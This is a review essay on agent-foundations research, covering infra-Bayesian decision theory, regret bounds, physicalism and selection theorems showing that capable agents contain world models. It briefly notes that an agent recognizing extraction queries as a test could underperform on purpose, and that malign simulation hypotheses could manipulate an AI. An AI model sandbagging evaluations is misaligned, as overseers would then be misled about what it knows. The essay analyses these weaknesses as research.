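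Then someone announces that the ball is not yellow. If the agent updates each distribution separately, the probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The red-or-yellow ticket is still worth 1/3, but the other's value has dropped to 0, so the agent would pay to swap. Yet the two tickets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the announcement should not affect the choice between them. Such an agent could make a plan and then abandon it at a predictable loss.

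Infra-Bayesianism solves this by keeping track of the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. An affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it assigns a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation of f is the smallest value they assign to f. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of each μ that fits the event and adds to b the return it would have expected from the excluded branches. It then rescales the a-measures so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is still worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is still worth 1.

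Let q be the probability of drawing black from the urn, which leaves 2/3 − q for yellow. Both tickets pay on yellow, so the offset is 2/3 − q. The red-or-yellow ticket is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which is 1/3 in the worst case, and the black-or-yellow ticket is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, so the black-or-yellow ticket is still preferred, as it was originally. Separate updating reversed this preference because it treated an urn without black balls as the worst case for the black-or-yellow ticket, although that ticket would probably have won on yellow in such an urn. With a single distribution, the offset is the same for both tickets and so cannot affect the choice, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

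### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause, recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them. Agents that take both usually find the opaque box empty.

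An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the prediction as an unknown within a credal set, but naively planning for the worst case gives the wrong answer. If the prizes are 1 and 10, taking one box might yield nothing, while taking both guarantees at least 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore added what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward whenever its choice differs from the prediction. The worst case is then always a correct prediction, so taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

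A participant in an online discussion objected that this only works because the modeler builds in the answer, since a modeler who has to mark the inconsistent cases by hand might as well cross them out. Kosoy answered that newer versions of the formalism don't need the infinite reward, because they let the probability of an inconsistent case vanish. She also thought the objection missed the point, which concerns agents that have to *learn* how their environment responds to them. Classical reinforcement learners reach the best reward in the original Newcomb problem, but they can fail to reach it in repeated games of this general kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the environment is pseudocausal, which roughly means that the environment doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations its own policy makes impossible. That seems a fair restriction for a learner, since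 an agent that observes something its hypothesis rules out has to drop the hypothesis.

Aryal and colleagues ran a version with an imperfect predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is a, the expected reward is

p(20a − 11) + 11 − 10a.

Taking one box is better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 2. But the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn, and any method that compares whole policies would have found the same answer. The run confirms that the code works but doesn't test Kosoy's claim about learning.

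### Regret against the best guarantee

Regret normally compares an agent with the best policy for its actual environment. If nature can choose freely from a credal set, that standard is often out of reach, so infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with the best reward it could have guaranteed had it known the right credal sets. For a model M that assigns a set M(a) to each action a, the regret over T rounds is

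Reg = T · max_a min_{μ∈M(a)} E_μ[r] − (the agent's expected total reward),

in the worst environment consistent with M. Nature may pick a different distribution from the set every round and may react to the agent's past choices.

Kosoy proved the first bounds of this type for multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips is stable, but residents divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The city can therefore learn the expected total and plan for the worst-case division of it.

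Her algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results either bear out the promise or shrink the list. It is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret after N rounds is at most of order

R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C.

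D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of equations that define a credal set, and C is the range of the reward. R and S describe the geometry of the problem, and S is small when a credal set barely touches the space of possible distributions. Since total regret grows as √N, the average regret per round halves each time N quadruples. If misleading hypotheses always make clearly different predictions from the true one, total regret grows only as log N.

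These bounds apply to credal sets defined by equations. Credal sets defined by inequalities can be far harder to learn. Kosoy constructed a family of problems in which, as the credal sets approach simple inequalities, every algorithm has regret of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension. For D = 21 this is N^0.9, close to the linear regret of an algorithm that doesn't learn.

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theory covers much more general decisions. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a class of problems is, to credal sets. Suppose the agent has an estimate of how its environment behaves. Some models would have produced nearly the same observations, so the agent can't yet exclude them, and its next action should do reasonably well under all of them. The coefficient dec(ε) is the regret it must still risk in one round when ε sets how closely a model has to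 match the estimate. The main theorem states that

Reg ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where β limits the total error of the agent's estimates, α limits how much they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and the estimates are good, regret grows roughly as √T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

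The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. One extra bettor makes money when the forecasts are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit forever, so the forecasts cannot stay wrong for long. For K hypotheses and a failure probability of δ, β is at most ln(2K/δ), which is only about 19 for a million hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure.

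An agent with low regret in this sense can still do better than the guaranteed minimum when its environment is favorable. Several models can be true at once, some much more specific than others, and the regret bound holds for each true one. The agent therefore does about as well as the best guarantee that any true model in its class provides.

For environments with a small number of states, the theory gives a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. For large T this improves on the previous best bound, which grew as T^(2/3), but it is still very far from practical. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per episode only after 10¹⁴ episodes. An agent might learn much faster than its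 bound, but Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues presented their program as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. In ordinary two-armed bandits with a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

They then let each arm's chance of paying out change unpredictably every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. It beat the Bayesian agents in the worst case, but those agents were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm, as the paper acknowledges, so this experiment shows only that a Bayesian agent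 can do worse when its prior is bad.

The most informative test had one arm that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that gave the same reward with probability 0.3. The agents did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the 0.7 probability also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case across risky and non-risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky.

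| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in risky worlds and avoided the losses of a badly misinformed one. But its caution led to a high regret of 39.6 in safe worlds. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull there, so it chose the worse arm 99 times. Because it avoided the better arm, it never gathered evidence that the arm was safe.

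The misinformed Bayesian is also an extreme comparison. The reported regrets imply that the trap went off on 1 percent of pulls. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often, and assigned risky worlds a probability r, would expect 0.7 − 10r from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it would avoid the trap whenever r was above 4 percent. In this experiment, modest ordinary doubt would have protected a Bayesian about as well as the worst-case rule did.

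None of these agents contains a neural network. Their beliefs are short lists of a-measures, and they choose between two options in problems where no state carries over between rounds. Even so, their regret grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (which neural networks do) as open problems.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

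Everything so far describes the world through the agent's own actions and observations. Naturalized induction is the problem of reasoning about a universe that contains the agent. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, address it with hypotheses about both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computations. The agent is uncertain about the physical state and, because it cannot run every program, about the outputs too. Each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own terms.

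The central tool is the bridge transform, which determines from such a hypothesis which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. By this test, a calculator that displays 221 computes 13 × 17, because it would have displayed a different number if the product were different. A rock does not compute the product, because it would have stayed the same. An agent can locate itself by finding where its own program runs, and its goals can be about which computations take place anywhere in the universe. Unlike AIXI, it would have no privileged viewpoint and would not be restricted to goals about its own observations.

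The drawback is that this commits the formalism to the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. A universe with a simulated mind in agony could then never rank below the same universe without that mind, and most people would strongly disagree. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the formalism. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, though physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

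Physicalist Superimitation depends on this machinery. In this protocol, an AI infers its user's goals from the user's policy and then pursues them. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the bridge transform would find the programs that are running, and a measure of agency would pick out the agents among them. The AI would then have to identify its user among these agents before inferring any goals. An earlier version, PreDCA, narrowed the search to "precursors", agents that could have prevented the AI from running by acting differently, such as a user who could have left it switched off. Kosoy's main concern about PreDCA was that its definition of a precursor might have serious holes.

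The protocol also has to cope with malign priors, which Filan (2022) discussed with Kosoy in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An AI that takes simple hypotheses seriously may give weight to one in which a powerful being is simulating it, and that being could then try to manipulate it. Kosoy proposes discarding such hypotheses before they can affect what the AI does. One critic replied that if the AI has good reason to think it is in a simulation, no design can protect it from whoever runs the simulation.

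Kosoy hopes people will eventually build a superintelligence using the protocol or a successor, but only after the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have withstood extensive theoretical scrutiny.

### The objection from Napoleon

In 2023, a researcher with a background in pure mathematics published a largely critical assessment of infra-Bayesianism after studying it for three months under Kosoy's mentorship. He agreed that capable agents can be seen as approximations of ideal ones, but doubted that the approximation would be close enough to matter by the time AI became dangerous. Napoleon had goals, pursued them fairly consistently and prepared for bad outcomes, so he loosely approximated an infra-Bayesian agent. Yet understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning better would not have helped the British generals predict him, or his schoolteachers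 raise him to be peaceful.

This argument applies under any paradigm. The reviewer could easily imagine AI moving away from deep learning, but he expected the replacement to be another tangle of heuristics and would have been "profoundly surprised" if it were clean and understandable. If he is right, a change of paradigm would not by itself make the theory useful. Kosoy hopes the theory will help people *build* an AI that follows it, and the Napoleon example is no evidence against that. The reviewer answered that opaque training would probably produce dangerous AI first. Kosoy guessed that viewing systems not designed this way as approximations would still bring useful insights, but neither of them had evidence on how good the approximation is.

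He also found surprisingly few results for such imposing mathematics, though he thought the output impressive for a theory that basically two people had worked on for a few years. This complaint is now partly outdated, because the regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 are real theorems about learning without realizability, the problem that motivated the theory. It still holds for physicalism and the alignment protocol, which have no comparable results.

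### What would bind a trained network

Some of the theorems already apply to neural networks. Kosoy's lower bounds hold for every possible policy, so a network could not learn her family of near-inequalities quickly either. The bounds limit what a network can guarantee in certain artificial problems, but they imply nothing about its goals or its behavior elsewhere.

Only the upper bounds could support a safety argument, and they apply to particular algorithms that no AI developer uses. To extend one to a trained network, researchers would first need a class of models that is small enough to learn and contains at least one true model of the environment where the network will operate. They would then have to show that the network has low regret on every model in the class. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because it samples only some environments, while the guarantee has to cover every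 environment consistent with a model, including those that react to the network. Training doesn't favor low regret on every model by default either, since gradient descent usually lowers an average loss. A proof that some form of adversarial training leads to low infra-Bayesian regret would connect infra-Bayesianism to deep learning.

Even that would guarantee only a high score on the theorem's reward function. If that function doesn't capture what people want, a network with low regret pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

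## Selection theorems: what training must produce in a capable agent

A selection theorem is a result about what an agent must be like if a process such as evolution or gradient descent has produced it and it performs well across many environments, given only the kind of environment and the kind of success. Nobody has to have specified the agent, whereas the upper bounds of infra-Bayesianism apply to agents that someone builds to a specification.

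### What kind of thing is a goal?

In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of data a function takes in and what kind it returns. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth wanted the same information about agents. The first part is representation, which covers the agent's main components and the mathematical objects that describe them. In theoretical work, a utility function usually describes the agent's goal and a probability distribution describes its world model (its information about how its environment works), but these may be the wrong objects. The second part is interfaces, meaning what each component takes in and returns. A utility function, for example, might take in the outcomes of bets, states of the whole world or, as Wentworth believes of human goals, variables inside the agent's own world model. The third part is embedding, which is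 how the components relate to the neurons or weights that make up the agent.

One commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that theorems should settle such questions. He expected researchers to pick whichever description of human preferences suits their purpose. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the description they pick. For example, if a forecaster thinks a train will come at either two o'clock or four, a description that allows only one best estimate gives three o'clock, when the forecaster expects no train.

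Wentworth wanted theorems that cover natural selection, machine learning and economic competition. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds the case of a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others. A single theorem can cover all of these if it describes the solutions that score well, because then the process that found them doesn't matter. It might describe the best strategies, most of the good ones, or "broad" optima, whose neighbors also score well. Singular learning theory has a result about broad optima for Bayesian learners.

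Wentworth suggested looking to biology for conjectures. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he asked whether a general theorem about agents explains this. His other favorite cases include E. coli and financial markets, both topics of episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022).

### Coherence theorems and committees

The most familiar candidates are the coherence theorems. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original drink and three cents less. Coherence theorems generalize this example and are usually taken to show that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. To predict how real agents will behave, we must also assume that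 a selection process can find the better strategy and favors it.

*Some Existing Selection Theorems* lists the theorems' hidden assumptions. The environment must present the agent with well-defined bets, there is usually a resource that works like money, and the agent must have no internal state that affects its preferences. Wentworth thinks these assumptions are the main reason the theorems fail for real agents, especially humans.

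The essay *there are no coherence theorems* goes further and argues that no theorem states what the AI safety community has claimed for about fifteen years. A participant in the essay's discussion called its title "just straightforwardly wrong" and replied that a critic would need a better argument against completeness, the assumption that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

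A committee of two shows why this assumption matters. One member cares only about price and the other only about speed, and the committee swaps what it holds only if at least one member gains and neither loses. Let option A score 5 on price and 1 on speed, let B score 1 and 5, and let A⁺ score 6 and 1. A committee that holds A accepts A⁺ but refuses B. One that holds B refuses both A and A⁺. If the committee were maximizing a single utility function U, these choices would require

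U(B) ≥ U(A⁺) > U(A) ≥ U(B),

which is impossible. Yet nobody can drain the committee's resources with a series of swaps, because no swap it accepts leaves either member worse off.

Wentworth found this "subagents" result while trying to apply the coherence theorems to financial markets. A market seems to be a clear example of a system that nobody can exploit, but economists know that it doesn't generally behave like a single utility maximizer. Once the theory allows for internal state, such as who currently owns what, the natural type signature is a committee of utility maximizers. Wentworth proved this only for choices without uncertainty and conjectured that it also holds with uncertainty.

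The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, illustrates the role of selection. Suppose a trader can repeatedly bet any fraction of their wealth at even odds with a 60 percent chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximizes expected wealth, but leaves only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money after 20 bets. Betting 20 percent each time maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. In the long run, wealth then grows by about 2 percent per bet, and with probability 1 no other strategy makes it grow faster. Traders who act as if they value the logarithm of wealth will therefore eventually own most of the money, although this doesn't imply that anyone *should* value it.

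### The good regulator and its repair

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title implies that anything that controls its environment well contains a world model, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof establishes much less. The proof assumes that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and concludes that the regulator's policy must be deterministic. Conant and Ashby then called this policy a model, so even a policy of doing the same thing in every state would count as one.

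Wentworth's repair, the "Gooder Regulator Theorem", adds a delay between observing and acting, and lets the task vary. The agent stores a summary M of its observations X. It later receives further information Y, which affects what it should do, and it must act using only M and Y. Selection favors good outcomes and small summaries. If the tasks vary enough with Y, the best summary is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior over the system's state given X.

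Suppose X is a barometer reading and the later task is a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, one bit is enough, because the agent only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If Y can set the odds to any value, the agent has to remember the probability itself. How much of a world model an agent needs in order to be selected therefore depends on the range of tasks. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a separate memory from the start, which is part of what one would like to prove.

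### Does agent-like behavior require agent-like structure?

The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also contain something like a world model, goals and a planning process. Wentworth included the question in his program and wrote a post clarifying it in 2022. It matters for alignment because any plan to inspect or edit an AI's goals depends on the AI having some component that contains them.

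The obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history. It could behave exactly like a skilled planner without planning, but it would be enormous. With only two possible observations per step, a table that covers 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ rows for the last step alone, whereas a program that models the environment and searches for good actions might fit in a few pages.

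Alex Altair's formalization uses this difference in size. It considers policies with reasonably short descriptions that perform well on average across a broad class of environments. The conjecture is that good enough performance under such a length limit guarantees some degree of agent structure. Structure comes in degrees because real systems may have fuzzy boundaries between their parts, or mix up their world model with their planning. One way to handle this is to define an ideal agent and measure how far a given system is from it.

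Nobody has proved a general theorem of this kind. How to measure structure is itself an unsolved problem, and Kosoy's measure of agency does not solve it because it gives the same score to any two programs with the same policy. The world-model theorems avoid the problem because they concern only information about the environment. They do not establish whether the agent has separate goals or plans.

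### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They were arguing against the kind of shortcut that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, in which an intelligent system acts well without an internal representation of the world because the world is its own best model. The 2025 result is instead about what an agent needs in order to pursue many different goals in a single environment.

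Adapting to changes requires more knowledge. Suppose the pressure in a boiler and the reading on its gauge always agree. An agent that knows how both develop over time can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if somebody jams the gauge.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probability P_ss′(a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ stays fixed over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal is to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. For instance, a repair robot's goal might be either to fix a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer.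 A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The only assumption about the agent's ability is that, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

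When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets:

1. Pick a transition to measure, from s to s′ by action a, and a number of attempts N.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with action a, and then the transition has to occur at most k times in N attempts. Or it can begin with some other action b, and then the transition has to occur more than k times.
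3. Record only the agent's first action, which reveals which of the two it is betting on.
4. Repeat for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find the first k at which the agent bets on "at most k". Call it k*.
5. Estimate the transition probability as (k* − ½)/N.

Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for returning to s and taking action a and one for the result, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The agent only has to take the first action of the plan.

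Suppose the true probability is 0.3, N is 100 and δ is 0.1. At k = 29, "at most" wins with probability 0.462 and "more than" with probability 0.538. Betting on "at most" would give the agent only 86 percent of the best possible chance, below the required 90 percent, so it must bet on "more than". At k = 30 the probabilities are 0.549 and 0.451, and for the same reason the agent must bet on "at most". The switch therefore comes at exactly 30, and the estimate is 0.295. The printed bound is looser. With n = 201 it allows an error of

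√[(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) / (200 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.048.

A much less capable agent, with δ = 0.9, could be off by up to 0.145 at the same depth. But if it kept the same δ on goals of depth 1,801, the bound would again be 0.048. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model of its environment if it achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible performance on very long goals.

Rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety, are harder to recover. If the transition has a probability of 0.005, it most likely won't happen at all in 100 attempts, so a perfect agent bets on "at most 0", just as it would if the transition were impossible. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also rules out irreversible disasters, the traps that are a major problem in Kosoy's theory.

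The theorem doesn't apply to goals the agent must achieve in a single step, and Richens and colleagues proved that no similar theorem could. If every action in an environment has the same effect, any choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The behavior of an optimal but shortsighted agent therefore need not reveal anything about those probabilities.

### What happened in the experiment

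Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. If a transition has probability 0.8, 100 successes in a row are less likely than 13 failures in a row but more likely than 14. As in the original procedure, the point where the agent changes its bet reveals the probability.

The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. After 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 600. After 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. Longer goals thus make the recovered probabilities more accurate, but only as far as the agent has learned the environment.

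All the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the bound. This is encouraging for the method, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces world models, because each agent learned an explicit model from its exploration and planned with it. The experiment tested whether that model could be recovered from the agent's choices alone.

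Practical use would need far more queries. The toy environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and, for each action, about 10¹⁸ transitions. Richens and colleagues leave scalable versions to future work, but hope these will let people extract a world model from a capable black-box agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

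### Average performance and hidden states

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) explicitly places his work in Wentworth's program and removes several of these restrictions. His agents may act at random, need to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and may see only part of their environment.

Nayebi's argument starts from a single bet on whether an event will happen. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets against it with probability w. Its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w, so relative to the best possible chance it loses δ = 0.75w. An average loss of 0.03 on such bets means the agent makes the wrong bet only 4 percent of the time. When a bet is close to even, a wrong choice barely lowers the chance of winning, so a small loss is little evidence that the agent chose correctly. Nayebi therefore sets a margin γ and counts only bets on events whose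 probability differs from one half by at least γ.

In a fully visible environment, he then bounds the average error over all transitions by

t_γ/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/n),

where n is now the number of attempts, δ̄ is the average loss, c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t_γ = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]. With γ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.01, the first two terms add up to about 0.032. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer. Under Richens and colleagues' assumption, longer goals can make up for a high failure rate, but an agent that is good only on average may be completely wrong about a few transitions however long the goals are.

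Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action amounts to intervening in the environment, the probabilities recovered from such behavior describe what would happen after each intervention but don't settle counterfactual questions. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure exactly those who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the rest from recovering. An agent can choose perfectly without knowing which is true.

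Richens and colleagues had left open the case where part of the environment is hidden. The agent's bets then depend on a mixture of the states it might be in, and different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behavior. Nayebi replaces transitions with tests, each of which asks whether some event will be observed if the agent takes a given series of actions. An agent makes the same even-odds bet whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so these bets aren't enough to recover the probability. But one can also ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.65, and prefers the lottery from 0.75 upward, the estimate is 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average loss of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

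Another of Nayebi's theorems shows that an agent with low regret can't have a memory that merges histories which call for opposite, confident bets. For example, an agent might reach a junction that looks the same whether it saw a red or a blue light earlier, but where the left door is safe with probability 0.8 after red and 0.2 after blue. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it loses at least 37.5 percent of the best possible performance on average over the two. A belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, is one kind of memory that distinguishes such histories, and other researchers have looked for belief states inside transformers.

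Nayebi derives further results for tests with more structure. If the tests fall into separate groups, memory must preserve the relevant distinctions in each group. If the environment switches between regimes that call for opposite bets, memory must track the current regime, which he compares to the role of emotion in animals. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must have equivalent memories if neither remembers more than the tests require. That is a strong condition, and there is no obvious reason to expect a large network trained on varied data to meet it.

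### From the policy to the inside of the network

Richens and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes one particular input. In the example with 100 attempts, though, the agent has to make only a single comparison for each goal, such as whether more than 30 successes are likely. The number 0.3 appears only when someone compares the agent's answers across many goals. So the theorem implies that the information is in the weights, which determine all the answers, but not that the network computes 0.3 on any single occasion or stores it in a form that anyone could find by looking inside.

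A giant table of goals and first moves would also satisfy the theorem. Ruling it out would require showing that a network of limited size can't store such a table and must use something more compact, and then that the compact alternative resembles a model. Altair's limit on description length is meant to close the same gap. Richens and colleagues are clear that they prove the information exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

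Nayebi's memory theorem comes closer to a claim about internals, since it implies that an agent must be in different internal states after certain pairs of histories. But this is a weak constraint on transformers, which keep all histories distinct simply by retaining the whole text so far as input. The theorem doesn't require the network to summarize its history as a belief state.

Interpretability researchers can look for world models directly, often by training a second, simpler model, called a probe, to read features such as the position in a board game from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. Their own method needs no training and no access to the weights, but it can miss knowledge that an agent has and uses badly, which a probe might find. Their method also recovers how states change,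 while a probe usually recovers the current state.

### From competent agents to networks as trained

Every result so far has the form "if an agent performs this well, then it has this structure", so it applies to a trained agent only if gradient descent produces that level of performance. Training lowers an average loss on the tasks that developers choose, and real agents do very well on some goals and fail completely on others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore drops the assumption of uniform competence. It builds a separate set of goals for each transition, chosen so that the best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on one set provably knows that part of its environment, but the result implies nothing about the rest.

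This is more realistic, but checking the assumption is awkward. The goals in these proofs are close to quiz questions about transition probabilities, so an agent that answers them well unsurprisingly knows the probabilities. Measuring how often an agent achieves such a goal requires letting it attempt the transition many times, and anyone watching could estimate the probability by counting. The extraction procedure therefore adds something only when there is another reason to trust the agent's competence, such as success on related tasks. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice. If some of these resemble what developers already train and test for, the theorems will become much more useful.

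The assumption also fails if an agent underperforms on purpose. If a system recognized the questions as a test and bet badly, the procedure would produce a wrong model.

The older theorems also need an extra premise about the selection process. A dominated strategy disappears only if the process can reach a better one and the difference affects the score. Gradient descent makes small local changes and may stop at a solution that is good enough. Which solution it finds depends on inductive bias, so a full selection theorem for neural networks would need something like the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent that singular learning theory still lacks.

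### Little follow-up, and perhaps the wrong category

Wentworth claimed that his program had a lot of "surface area", meaning that many newcomers could contribute without first reading the whole alignment literature. Thomas Kwa, who reviewed the post a couple of years later, still found it valuable but had seen little research on selection theorems since. He wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that point. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* page supports his observation that little research followed. It lists 20 posts, of which 13 date from 2021 and 2022 and only one from 2023. Several of the later posts explain results from elsewhere, including two on Richens and Everitt's theorem.

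Machine learning researchers have made most of the progress, not all of it under Wentworth's label. Kwa's complaint therefore fairly describes the online community, but the theorems of 2024 to 2026 have made it out of date for the subject as a whole. Those theorems address one item on Wentworth's list, the world model. There has been much less progress on goals, which he cared about most.

A reviewer who writes as DragonGod liked the program but thought that "agent" might be the wrong category. Large language models at the time were already powerful with only pretraining, and they didn't fit the usual picture of a goal-pursuing system. If such systems turned out to matter most, theorems about agents wouldn't apply to them. He proposed asking what kinds of "artifact" any optimization process produces, whether or not the artifact is an agent.

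The newer theorems partly answer this objection. They assume only that an agent chooses actions well when given a goal, and nothing about its architecture or motives. Nayebi's bets could even apply to a system that only answers questions about the future. Richens and colleagues observe that developers have also moved toward agents by building systems to carry out long tasks. The objection still holds for a pure predictor that nobody asks to pursue a goal, because a theorem about competence at many-step goals doesn't apply to it.

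Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the program more useful than most proposals of its kind, but he was more excited about studying particular routes to AGI than abstract models of agents. He also asked how a selection theorem would help to *solve* alignment if there is a problem to solve. Wentworth answered that researchers don't know what to align an AI with because they don't yet know what kind of thing human values are. He added that they also don't know what to look for inside a network that might contain an unwanted goal.

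### If the paradigm changes

DragonGod expected selection theorems to survive almost any change in architecture or training method. He compared them to a limit on sorting. Sorting 1,000 items by comparing pairs takes at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case, whatever the method or computer. The comparison is apt, but it also shows how such a result can stop being relevant. Radix sort files items by their digits without comparing them to each other, so it isn't subject to the limit.

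The premises of the world-model theorems don't mention neural networks or gradient descent, so the conclusions would also hold for systems built under a new paradigm, unless those systems failed the premises. Such systems might pursue only immediate goals, or work in environments that keep changing or contain irreversible steps. Today's systems can fail the premises in the same ways. The theorems' independence from neural networks is a drawback in the present paradigm, since nobody has yet used them to learn something new about a large trained network.

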